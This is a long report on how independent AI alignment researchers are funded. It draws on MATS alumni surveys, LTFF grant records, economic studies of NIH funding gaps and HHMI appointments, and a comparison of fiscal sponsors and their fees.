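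Researchers have reason not to criticise a funder publicly, because the field has few funders and they may need that one again. Hepburn put off writing for a long time because he expected to relive painful experiences and produce an angry rant. Grant records don't show who left in frustration either, since a fund's figures don't distinguish these grantees from those who finished a project and moved on to something better.

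But the people who contacted Hepburn are no more representative than those who publish. He noticed that he heard many more bad stories after telling his own. People who found a well-paid job within two weeks of being refused a grant had little reason to write to him or anyone else. Manifund's examples have the opposite bias, because it chose its best results to show donors.

Some people rule themselves out before they apply. In 2023 a founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, making the case for more organisations like his own, argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk of independent research. Byrnes is a partial exception, since he had children and a full-time job but made the move only once he had a grant. Accounts of losing a grant leave out people who looked at the terms and never applied, although insecure funding may have affected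 them as much as it affected Möhn.

Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many independent researchers there are. Bene looked for a census of the AI safety workforce that separated stable jobs from fellowships, fixed-term posts and grant-funded independent work, but could not find one.

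## What grantees produced and where they went next

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) contains the nearest thing to a count of independent alignment researchers. It puts the total number of full-time technical researchers in the field at 277, with a range of 99 to 558. The author mostly added up the staff of known organisations, and looked for everyone else in about six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a selective site for alignment research. About 80 people there, with a range of 15 to 150, did not work at any organisation on the list.

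These 80 people included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, participants in programmes such as MATS, and master's and PhD students. An earlier version of the estimate counted independent researchers separately, but the author later merged them into this larger group. If half of the 80 were independent, about one in seven technical researchers was independent. The estimate also leaves out independent researchers who had not posted on the forum in those months, probably mostly newcomers.

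The same author's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical researchers at 67 active organisations. It has no row for people outside those organisations, although a few rows list a single person, such as Steven Byrnes. Someone living on a six-month grant without much of a public profile does not appear.

The LTFF made about 13 grants a month in the 11 months from May 2023, according to its records. If each lasted 6 to 12 months, between 80 and 160 were running at any time. Those included grants to organisations, students and people outside AI, so the fund was probably supporting well under 100 independent alignment researchers at once. Other researchers had money from Open Philanthropy, Manifund or their own savings.

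### Where MATS graduates went

MATS has published the best figures on careers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. MATS also followed up the 36 people on its four-month extension in spring 2024, who continued projects from the main programme. The extension participants are a closer match for independent researchers on short grants, because they generally had to get their own funding from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, but they had help from mentors and research managers, which most independent researchers lack.

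| | First four programmes | Spring 2024 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | Early to mid 2024 | About December 2024 |
| Respondents | 72 | 18 |
| Response rate | 46% | 50% |
| Working independently | 29% | 33% |
| In a job | 49% working or interning on alignment | About 17% at established organisations |
| In a PhD | No separate figure | 22% |
| Without work | No separate figure | 17% |

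The 29 per cent in the larger survey is about 21 people, out of roughly 157 alumni of those MATS programmes. At least 13 per cent of all alumni were therefore working independently, even if none of those who didn't respond were. The survey did not establish who was paying them, and some may have been living on savings.

About half of the 72 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer. If those who didn't give details accepted offers at the same rate, roughly 25 of the 72 had found a job this way since MATS.

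The extension figures look worse, with three of the 18 respondents lacking a paid position about five months after the extension ended, though each respondent counts for nearly 6 percentage points. Funders had generally chosen to support these people within the previous year, and MATS had selected them from 50 applicants. MATS described their unemployment as partly a failure of its own help for people leaving the programme. It also blamed a lack of backup plans, difficulty in moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in skills or experience.

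The number who found jobs is unclear. MATS's summary reports 6 per cent at technical safety organisations, while the main text reports about 17 per cent at established organisations. The larger figure may include jobs outside safety. For example, one person took a technical job at a leading AI company but did not work on safety there.

Many of those working independently would probably have preferred a job. Of the sixteen people who described their plans near the end of the extension, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone planning to join a leading AI company and then doing so. Several people were continuing independent research while they looked for something permanent. PhD places were easier to get, and two people whose first choice was a PhD were doing one.

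Jobs had been even scarcer in 2022. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that summer but very few found work. He thought they had come about two years too early.

More recent figures are less useful for this question because they don't separate employees from independent researchers. MATS reported in the call for applications to its ninth programme that 80 per cent of people who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded start-ups in the field. For the summer 2026 programme, it gave about the same percentages and counted 446 fellows over four years. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent were either employed in alignment or working on it independently. The overall share has hardly changed, but it would have stayed the same even if many independent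 researchers had taken jobs in the field.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An analysis of the results gives neither a response rate nor a figure for independent researchers. Its employment figures are hard to believe, because they show every respondent from one group at both a safety organisation and a leading AI company. The funding figures are more plausible. About 90 per cent of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth programmes had received funding after MATS, compared with about 25 per cent of the 63 from the seventh and eighth. Recent graduates had had less time to get grants, but they may also have had less need for them, because more could go straight into a job or a longer stay at MATS.

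### What they published

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often on the forum LessWrong. About three-quarters of the extension group published their results in some form. Between 43 and 57 per cent of that group had a paper accepted after peer review, depending on which of MATS's two descriptions is right.

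Forum posts are quick to write and reach people who already work on alignment, but universities and funders outside the field give them little weight. To address this, the LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 in 2023 to turn finished work into academic papers with the help of outside writers. The work showed how to steer a language model by adding numbers to its internal activity. According to Zhang and colleagues, it led to two preprints, but no journal or conference seemed to have published either by the time of their report.

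### The sparse autoencoder work

The LTFF's best-documented success with independent researchers was in interpretability. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, the activity levels of its artificial neurons. Interpreting neurons one at a time doesn't work well because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal documents and recipes. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

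A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity in one layer. The autoencoder then has to describe each record as a combination of features, which it learns during training, and rebuild the original activity from that description. If x is the recorded activity, the rebuilt version is

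x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a pattern of activity across the neurons and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(size of x − x̂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here the strengths are never negative. The left-hand part penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activity, the right-hand part penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, a layer of 500 neurons might have 2,000 possible features, with only about 20 active on any one word.

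Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If the passages are all about the same subject, the feature probably represents it. A stronger test is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers there turned the feature up, its model Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

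In 2023, Logan Smith and several colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models. Smith received four $40,000 grants from the LTFF, which also funded Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper. The fund described Smith's latest grant as support for a different project, building language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. Smith seems to have been free to work on something more promising, which is one of the main attractions of independent research.

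Anthropic published similar research slightly after the independent group. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up the grant, thought both groups' work was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability that year. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded to study sparse autoencoders, but did not name them or say how many.

A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft of the report strongly disagreed about the independent work. They thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because its evidence was strong enough for other researchers to build on, whereas the independent paper did not settle the matter. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

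The disagreement depends partly on what would have happened without the grants. Anthropic would presumably have published its research anyway, so the field would have had the main result only slightly later. The independent paper still gave other researchers evidence from a separate group, which is useful when a method is new. The grants may also have been worthwhile as training. If Anthropic did hire some of the grantees, $160,000 for two years of one researcher's work looks cheap even if the critic was right about the paper. But Anthropic could have afforded to train its own staff, so a charity might reasonably want more for its money than training Anthropic's recruits.

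Opinion of this kind of interpretability has since become less favourable. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes Google DeepMind pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work and quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in the area "misguided". Both points make the long-term value of the independent paper less certain, though neither is about its quality.

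The case is weak evidence about the typical grant, because Zhang and colleagues described in detail only seven of the 141 grants the fund paid in those 11 months, and they were writing partly for donors. A researcher deciding whether to live on grants would want to know what happened to the other 134.

### Working alone or joining an organisation

Wentworth's case for working independently depends on alignment having no shared body of theory. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he compared the field to the study of light before Newton, when each writer had to start from the foundations. He therefore wanted people who would bring in knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

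He also recognised two drawbacks. Independent researchers have to spend a lot of time explaining their approach, because nobody else shares it. He also quoted Adam Shimi's warning that most people who set out in a new direction end up in the obvious one that everybody has tried.

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that the real problem was a shortage of organisations, and called independent research a "band-aid" for it. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, though he had no solid method for estimating this. He also thought most people were more productive in a team and enjoyed it more. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, and expected little harm if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would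 otherwise have been unable to contribute at all. He had just started an organisation himself and acknowledged that he was biased.

Wentworth wrote mostly for people who want to choose their own problems, while Hobbhahn was worried mostly about those who had applied for jobs and been turned down. Both could be right, in which case it matters how many independent researchers belong to each group.

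The MATS figures suggest that Hobbhahn's group is large. Most of the extension group wanted jobs at organisations. In the 2024 alumni survey, 46 per cent of respondents said more connections to possible collaborators would help them, and 39 per cent wanted job recommendations. One described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful. But there were also people like Wentworth, including one respondent who had about ten projects in mind and planned to pursue them independently.

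The number of jobs at organisations has grown since 2023, but probably not by enough to employ everyone who wanted one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the technical workforce at organisations grew by 21 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have grown from about 340 people in 2022 to 604 in 2025, an increase of roughly 260. MATS alone trained 446 people in four years. The comparison is rough, because some of them went into policy, returned to universities or replaced people who left.

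The sparse autoencoder work supports Hobbhahn's view that people do better in teams, since its authors could check one another's results and share the coding. But they had no common employer, so the case doesn't show that they needed an organisation. It isn't a good example of Wentworth's argument either, since Anthropic was working on much the same idea.

Byrnes fits Wentworth's argument better. The 2025 count lists him as the only person in its category for research on the safety of AI that works like the human brain. Wentworth was also productive, at least by number of Alignment Forum posts. The 2022 estimate plots posts per person, and he was so far ahead that it includes a note to explain the outlier. A count of posts can't show whether his ideas are correct, and it might take many years to find out whether a new way of thinking about alignment is useful, so surveys of jobs and publications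 are a poor test of his argument.

MATS staff interviewed 31 people across the field in early 2024 for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The funders among them thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. This could be a sensible response to a lot of weak ideas. But a researcher who has to follow an existing agenda to get a grant has the insecurity of self-employment without much of the freedom, and might be better off in a team already working on that agenda.

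Kidd partly agrees with each side. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he argues that new directions often come from working on old ones, and that new researchers benefit greatly from mentors and from peers who criticise their ideas. But he thinks they should not have to write competitive applications to the LTFF so early in their careers. He would like some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore without a six-month deadline. Such funding would suit the research Wentworth has in mind much better than most of the grants on offer.

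Independent research has also produced some of the organisations that Hobbhahn wanted. One member of the extension group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Alex Altair, whom Transformer describes as an independent researcher, was hiring for his team, Dovetail, which had five people in the 2025 count. Hobbhahn suggested that a few people work together on independent funding for about half a year before deciding whether to start an organisation. A short grant is well suited to that, as long as somebody funds the next stage.

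### What AI costs a researcher working alone

AI has made some research much easier to do alone. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's early 2026 interview with Kidd, the host explains in the introduction that coding agents have begun to lower the engineering skill needed for AI research. A person with good ideas and ordinary programming ability can now run experiments that once needed an engineer, which weakens one of the practical arguments for joining a team.

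Grantees are at a disadvantage because employees of AI companies can use far more AI. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Spending at that rate would use up a $40,000 stipend in less than 17 days, leaving nothing for rent. Over six months, the same stipend comes to about $320 per working day, so OpenAI's median researcher uses AI worth more than seven times what someone like Smith had for all expenses.

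The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and some of its agents' work, such as monitoring large training runs, has no equivalent in a one-person project. Independent researchers can also use cheaper models or apply for computing credits. The $50,000 that Thinking Machines Lab offered in 2026 would cover about three weeks at the OpenAI rate, or much longer for someone who used AI less heavily. But in 2024, well before companies used AI on this scale, some people finishing the MATS extension already mentioned the price of computing as a reason to worry about working independently.

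Several kinds of alignment research don't need this much spending:

- Conceptual work, such as clarifying what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal, mainly needs time and people to discuss it with.
- Mathematical theory can proceed on a small budget, although AI is now good enough at mathematics that a theorist with more money may get further.
- Interpretability research on small models can run on modest hardware. Thiergart and MacDiarmid's project used a network that solves mazes and GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.
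- Small benchmarks and experiments on narrow questions can cost very little if the researcher chooses the question well.

The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical project in AI safety, which is less than OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. He wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on tasks that its trainers can't judge. He and his co-authors found that it often doesn't, even when it could probably have given the right answer. Models trained to score other models' responses tended to give higher scores to those that resembled ordinary internet text. The project produced a published paper and a benchmark that other researchers could use.

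Money matters more for research on the largest models or on large teams of AI agents, because a living stipend won't cover training a big model or repeating an experiment with hundreds of agents. Some work also needs access that outsiders can't buy. For example, only Anthropic could change Claude's internal activity for its Golden Gate demonstration. A job at an AI company doesn't always provide enough access either, since Transformer found that some employees had little more than academics. A funder that wants independent researchers to study current systems at scale will usually have to pay for AI separately from living costs, and the AI may well cost more.

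## What studies of academic science show about funding gaps

The MATS surveys recorded where alignment researchers ended up, but they don't show how steadier funding would have changed those outcomes. Nobody seems to have compared alignment grantees whose funding lapsed with similar grantees whose funding continued. Economists have made this kind of comparison in academic science, mostly among US biomedical labs that depend on NIH grants. They have also studied whether longer grants lead to better research, and how much money researchers would give up to get them.

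### When a renewal comes late

The R01, NIH's standard grant for a research project, usually lasts three to five years. The professor who runs the laboratory can then apply to renew it, but the new money sometimes arrives after the old money has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied grants that NIH eventually renewed. It compared staff in laboratories that waited more than 30 days for the new money with staff in laboratories whose renewals came on time. University payment records showed who had worked on each grant, and tax and earnings records showed what those people did afterwards.

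Among about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that depended on a single R01, a funding gap raised the chance of not working in the US by 3 percentage points. This was a 40 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. Among trainees (PhD students and postdocs), the increase was 6.1 points. Earnings also fell by 20 per cent. The gaps had no such effect on professors or on staff in laboratories with several grants.

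An earlier paper helps to explain this pattern. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) found that laboratories with a late renewal cut their spending by half from three months before the gap to a year after it, and by more than 90 per cent in the worst month. Most of the savings came from pay, although laboratories with other grants partly protected their staff. Universities can lend a laboratory money until its grant arrives, but this bridge funding rarely covers salaries, according to Tham and colleagues.

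"Not working in the US" is an imperfect measure of leaving science. About half of the additional people not working in the US seem to have left the country permanently, and some of them may have joined laboratories abroad. The measure also misses people who left science for other US jobs, such as a postdoc who went to work at a bank.

The study's main weakness is that NIH does not delay renewals at random. Tham and colleagues compared how outcomes changed in each group, which accounts for lasting differences between the laboratories but not for a problem that appears at the same time as the gap. For example, a laboratory whose research had started to go badly might have waited longer for its renewal and also lost staff who could see what was happening.

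### Funding that allows for failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his NIH funding if it failed. It worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for work that grew out of it.

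In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether scientists would take more risks if failure did them less harm. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US medical charity, funds people rather than projects. It usually appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for another source. NIH grants fund a particular project with agreed results, and renewal is less forgiving.

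Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. They removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. They then compared how each group's output changed, giving the most weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

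HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent. It nearly doubled the number in the top 1 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less, for their year, than anything they had written before their appointment. The rise in both successes and failures fits the idea that they were taking more risks.

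The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder that judged the HHMI scientists after 12 months would have seen no benefit.

About 15.5 per cent of HHMI-funded researchers lost their appointment at the first review, and 28.3 per cent of the rest lost it at the second, so about 61 per cent passed both. Most of those who passed both had roughly ten years of support. An alignment researcher with an 80 per cent chance at each six-month renewal has a lower chance, 51 per cent, of staying funded for two years.

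It is hard to say how much of the HHMI effect came from the length of the funding, because the scientists also got generous research budgets and detailed criticism from leading people in their fields. They did not publish more per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new. Matching on past papers would not correct for that, though this explanation fits the additional failures less well.

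### Whether researchers would take less money for more time

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, put the choice between money and time to US professors in a survey. Each professor saw a hypothetical grant with a random amount and a length of two to five years. They then said how large a second grant, lasting six to ten years, would have to be for them to like it equally. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher is

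v = αA^γ D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the length in years, and α differs from one researcher to another. The closer γ is to 1, the more the amount matters compared with the length. Under this formula, a researcher likes two grants equally if

A₂ = A₁ × (D₁/D₂)^((1−γ)/γ)

Myers and Tham estimated from the professors' answers that γ was about 0.77. The average first grant was about $782,000 for three and a half years, and the professors would have given up about $57,000 of it, or 7 per cent, for one more year. When Myers and Tham left out the tenth of the sample most willing to give up money, that amount fell to about $34,000.

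Myers and Tham's sample was large, at 4,175 professors, but only 3.3 per cent of the people they emailed completed the survey. Respondents and non-respondents had similar publication and grant records, and a statistical correction for non-response made little difference. The hypothetical choices are a bigger worry, because respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly.

The formula gives implausible results for someone who lives on a grant. It implies that a person with $40,000 for six months would be equally happy with about $32,400 for a year, which is $2,700 a month instead of about $6,700. Professors can accept less money for more time because their universities pay most of their salary. The average salary in this sample was about $157,000, and only about $25,000 of it came from grants and similar temporary funding.

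It would make more sense to ask grantees how much monthly pay they would give up for certainty. A six-month grant of $40,000 with an 80 per cent chance of another is worth $72,000 on average over the year. Leaving aside what they could earn elsewhere after a refusal, a researcher who would accept $65,000 for a guaranteed year is giving up $7,000 for security. A fund could learn how much applicants value security by offering them this choice.

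Myers and Tham also asked what the professors would do differently with a grant of a given size and length. Each chose two changes from a list of five that included working faster and pursuing riskier projects. With longer grants, professors cared less about speed whether or not they had tenure, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer moved the share choosing any particular change by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

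This makes the HHMI result look less general. Many HHMI scientists had tenure or were close to it when they were appointed, so long-term funding may mainly encourage risk among people whose jobs are already fairly secure. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure face reviews on a timetable that a longer grant doesn't change.

### The 2025 cancellations in the US

The NIH grant cancellations of 2025 were more severe than late renewals. Between February and August, NIH cancelled 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). PhD students held 279 of the grants, postdocs 100 and assistant professors 251, together more than a quarter of the total. The students lost an average of about $23,000 each, close to the LTFF's median AI safety grant.

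Oliveira and colleagues say that grant cancellations disproportionately affected early-career researchers. Their figures don't establish this, because the team did not compare the cancelled grants with everything NIH was funding. The team also had no data on what researchers did after their grants were cancelled.

The closest parallel to a personal alignment grant is the F31, a fellowship that NIH awards to an individual PhD student. NIH cancelled 251 of them. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes how freezes, appeals and reinstatements then kept changing which fellowships were active, so students went a long time without knowing whether they still had one. JJ Hepburn complained of much the same uncertainty while waiting for the LTFF. But an F31 student still has a university and a supervisor, who may find other money.

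Replacement grants were also harder to get. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports that NIH made 12,588 awards in 2025, 22 per cent below the previous decade's average of 16,099 a year. NIH also funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016. Alignment researchers had a comparable problem after FTX collapsed.

Early surveys suggest that many junior scientists felt the effects:

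- The National Postdoctoral Association found a threefold increase in job losses among US postdocs, which Udesky (2025) reported in *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses*.
- In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026), 68.6 per cent of early-career astrobiologists said that delayed or cancelled government funding was affecting their careers. Every respondent in the most junior group said so.
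- In a national survey by SciOPS, 81 per cent of academic scientists said that students or postdocs in their laboratories had become more worried about finding jobs.

*Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, a small pilot survey, includes a postdoc at Emory University who described losing her fellowship, and with it her salary, when NIH cancelled the programme.

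These surveys are much weaker evidence than the study of late renewals. They have no comparison group, and people who had lost funding had more reason to reply. Most also measure worry or disruption rather than how many people leave research, which will not be known for several years.

### How far the results apply to alignment

An independent alignment researcher resembles a trainee in a laboratory with one grant, but has no laboratory to move them onto another project or lend them a salary. This suggests that a gap would hurt them more than it hurt the trainees in Tham and colleagues' study, and that a second source of income would protect them, as other grants protected laboratory staff. Vanessa Kosoy, whose stipend came half from the LTFF and half from MIRI, should have been much safer than someone with one funder.

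Every laboratory in that study eventually got its money, but alignment researchers are often refused, which is presumably worse than a delay. However, grantees know their end date from the start, so they can save, apply early or keep some part-time work, whereas a laboratory technician may have little warning that a professor's renewal is late.

The grants in all these studies are also much longer than alignment grants. A laboratory with a five-year R01 faces one renewal, at the end of the five years. Someone on six-month grants needs nine renewals to work for the same period, and if a third of them came more than a month late, the researcher would have three gaps. Each gap might do less harm because the researcher had prepared for it, but preparing takes savings and research time.

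Alignment probably differs most from academic science in what researchers earn after losing funding. Biomedical staff who lost their funding earned less afterwards. The LTFF usually set stipends at about 70 per cent of industry pay, so a machine-learning researcher who left for industry might earn over 40 per cent more. In a funding gap, few such researchers would then be unemployed, but quite a lot would leave independent research, because people with good offers have less reason to wait for the next grant. Some would stay in the field by joining safety teams at AI companies. A philosopher or a self-taught theorist may have no good industry offer.

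The emigration result probably carries over least, since few independent researchers depend on a job for the right to stay where they live.

The HHMI study supports long funding mainly for people with strong records, which was roughly Evan Hubinger's view. It gives weaker support to Ryan Kidd's idea of funding some new researchers for one or two years without conditions. HHMI chose scientists who had already run laboratories and published important work, and a fund has far less evidence for judging a newcomer. Myers and Tham's results suggest that newcomers would use the additional time to work more slowly rather than take more risks. But their explanation was that untenured professors face a separate tenure review. Alignment grantees face only their next grant application, which a longer grant postpones, so longer grants might change their behaviour more than an assistant professor's.

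HHMI's practice of funding researchers for two years after refusing to renew them would be easier to copy. Two years is 40 per cent of a five-year appointment. The same proportion of a six-month, $40,000 grant is about ten weeks and $16,000, enough time to look for a job or another funder. Supporting five people this way would use the money for two new grants. When money is short, that would be a real loss to people who have not yet had a grant.

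### What alignment funders could measure

If the academic results carry over, researchers who wait more than a month for a renewal will probably leave alignment more often than those who don't. The difference should be largest among newcomers with a single funder, and small among people with savings or a second income. Most of those who leave will probably have jobs, often better-paid ones. Longer grants to established researchers should lead to more original work and more failed projects, although these effects might take years to show.

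Researchers could test some of this with the LTFF's files, which should show when each person applied, when they got an answer and how the managers scored them. The rise in the funding bar in the summer of 2023 is especially useful, because a score that was high enough for a grant before the rise could be too low after it. Comparing what later happened to people who got the same score before and after the change would be close to an experiment. It would measure the effect of being refused during a shortage, when there were few other funders to try. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary year.

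The main difficulty is sample size. A study would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 7.5 to 10.5 per cent, like the one in the biomedical laboratories. The LTFF made only about 820 grants in total. If refusals had a much bigger effect, say doubling the share who left alignment from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 people in each group would be enough. Several funders might have to combine their records to find even that many applicants close to the funding cutoff.

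A survey could also start before the next funding shortage. Raffaella Sadun and her colleagues had already assembled a sample of 2,466 US biomedical laboratories for a study of management when the government began to clash with universities. They used this sample to send six short questions to more than 13,000 PhD students and postdocs, including how likely they were to stay in academia (Harvard Gazette, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, 2026). MATS already surveys its several hundred former fellows. It would need to ask them when each grant ended, when the next money arrived, and what they lived on in between.

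## What fiscal sponsorship changes

The laboratories that waited for late NIH renewals at least had a university to run their payroll and keep their accounts. An independent alignment researcher can get some of this help from a fiscal sponsor, a charity that administers the grant for a fee. The sponsor doesn't normally provide the grant, so the researcher still has to find a funder.

### How the money moves

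Suppose a foundation awards $80,000 for a year of one person's research. The foundation pays the charity, which deducts its fee, records the rest as the project's money and pays the researcher from it, as an employee or a contractor. The charity also pays for things like travel and computing, keeps the accounts and files the necessary reports.

The charity is legally responsible for making sure the money is spent on charitable work. If it supervises a project too loosely, it can lose its tax-exempt status, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Sponsors therefore check expenses and sometimes refuse them.

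There are two common arrangements. In comprehensive sponsorship, which US lawyers call Model A, the project becomes part of the charity. The charity usually employs the researcher, and it owns everything the project has, including any unspent grant money. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* points out that the "fee" is an internal charge, because the charity is moving its own money from one fund to another.

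In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project stays legally separate. The charity accepts the grant and passes it on under an agreement about how the researcher will use it. The researcher remains responsible for their own tax and insurance. Northeastern University School of Law lists typical fees as 10 to 15 per cent for comprehensive sponsorship and 4 to 9 per cent for passing on a grant. A Model C sponsor may reimburse expenses instead of advancing the money, which is difficult for a researcher with no savings.

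Comprehensive sponsorship gives the charity the final say over the work as well as the money. In practice this may matter very little. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities promises founders that they will make the decisions while the sponsor oversees the finances. Someone like John Wentworth, who works alone so that he can choose his own problems, would give up legal control of his work, but a good sponsor has little reason to use that control against him. Political work is more of a problem. A US charity can't support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount of lobbying, so a researcher who also campaigns for AI laws would have to keep the campaigning separate from the sponsored research.

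### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

Ashgro, a US charity that specialises in AI safety, is the most obvious choice for someone working alone. Its *FAQs* list an independent technical researcher with a grant as an example of a strong candidate. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, hosts a few outside teams on the terms in its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. SparkWell, run by the nonprofit Anti Entropy, hosts new projects temporarily. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers the widest range of services and charges the most, according to its *Special Projects*.

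| Sponsor | Fee | Size or length | Services | One researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5 to 10% of the project's income | For projects too small to run their own charity | Employment, accounts, tax and legal compliance | Yes |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | At least $100,000 a year | Payroll, accounts, tax filings | Only with a large grant |
| SparkWell | 7% of money raised | 6, 12 or 24 months | Accounts, mentoring, help with becoming a separate organisation | Only if they want to found something |
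| Rethink Priorities | Usually from 14% | About $1.3 million a project so far | Employment, benefits, visas, recruitment, events | Unlikely |

Convergence and Rethink Priorities were advertising these terms in 2026. Ashgro was still offering sponsorship in January 2026, but its fee dates from 2025 or earlier. SparkWell's fee probably does too, so applicants should check both.

The fees are also hard to compare because some sponsors charge when money arrives and others charge when the project spends it. If a project received $200,000 and spent half of it in the first year, SparkWell would take $14,000 that year and Convergence about $7,000. The difference matters if the project ends early, because a sponsor that charges when money arrives will already have taken a fee on the unspent money.

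Convergence's minimum excludes most of the people the LTFF used to fund. A researcher with $40,000 for six months spends at a rate of $80,000 a year, which is below that minimum. Convergence also wants applicants to have strong funding prospects and to start within six months, though it promises a clear answer within two weeks of an introductory call.

Rethink Priorities is selective in a different way. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects, or about 8 per cent. This isn't quite an acceptance rate, because some of the 195 were presumably unsuitable or lost interest. The projects Rethink Priorities names are organisations with staff, such as Apollo Research and the forecasting group Epoch.

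Other sponsors might suit researchers better. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a list of resources for people starting AI safety organisations, describes Beacon as a new sponsor that protects researchers from bureaucracy. It also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which mainly helps university research groups. BERI invited individual researchers to apply during the pandemic and has since grown a good deal. It says it has supported more than 150 groups and projects, spending over $33 million since 2017. Its home page doesn't list a fee or state whether it still accepts individuals. The AI Alignment Foundation, also listed in the toolkit, offers independent researchers both grants and sponsorship.

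Applicants to Lightcone Commons may not need to find a sponsor, because the platform can act as one. It normally charges 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for the evaluators, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The 5 per cent total equals Ashgro's lowest rate and includes the cost of choosing the grants.

Location can still be an obstacle. Ashgro works with projects in most countries, but other sponsors have stricter rules. In *Seeking US-based co-signer for fiscal sponsorship*, Saavedra described working alone on AI safety in Nicaragua and wanting to use the Social Good Fund, a general US sponsor, to reach American funders. The agreement needed a US resident's signature, so he publicly asked for a volunteer, who would have had no financial liability and no further part in the project.

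### What the fee buys

With a fee of 5 to 10 per cent, Ashgro would keep $4,000 to $8,000 of an $80,000 grant. A researcher who needed the full $80,000 after the fee would have to ask for about $84,200 to $88,900. Some funders will readily add the difference. But a request 5 to 11 per cent larger for the same work is slightly worse value for the funder, which could matter for an applicant close to the funding bar.

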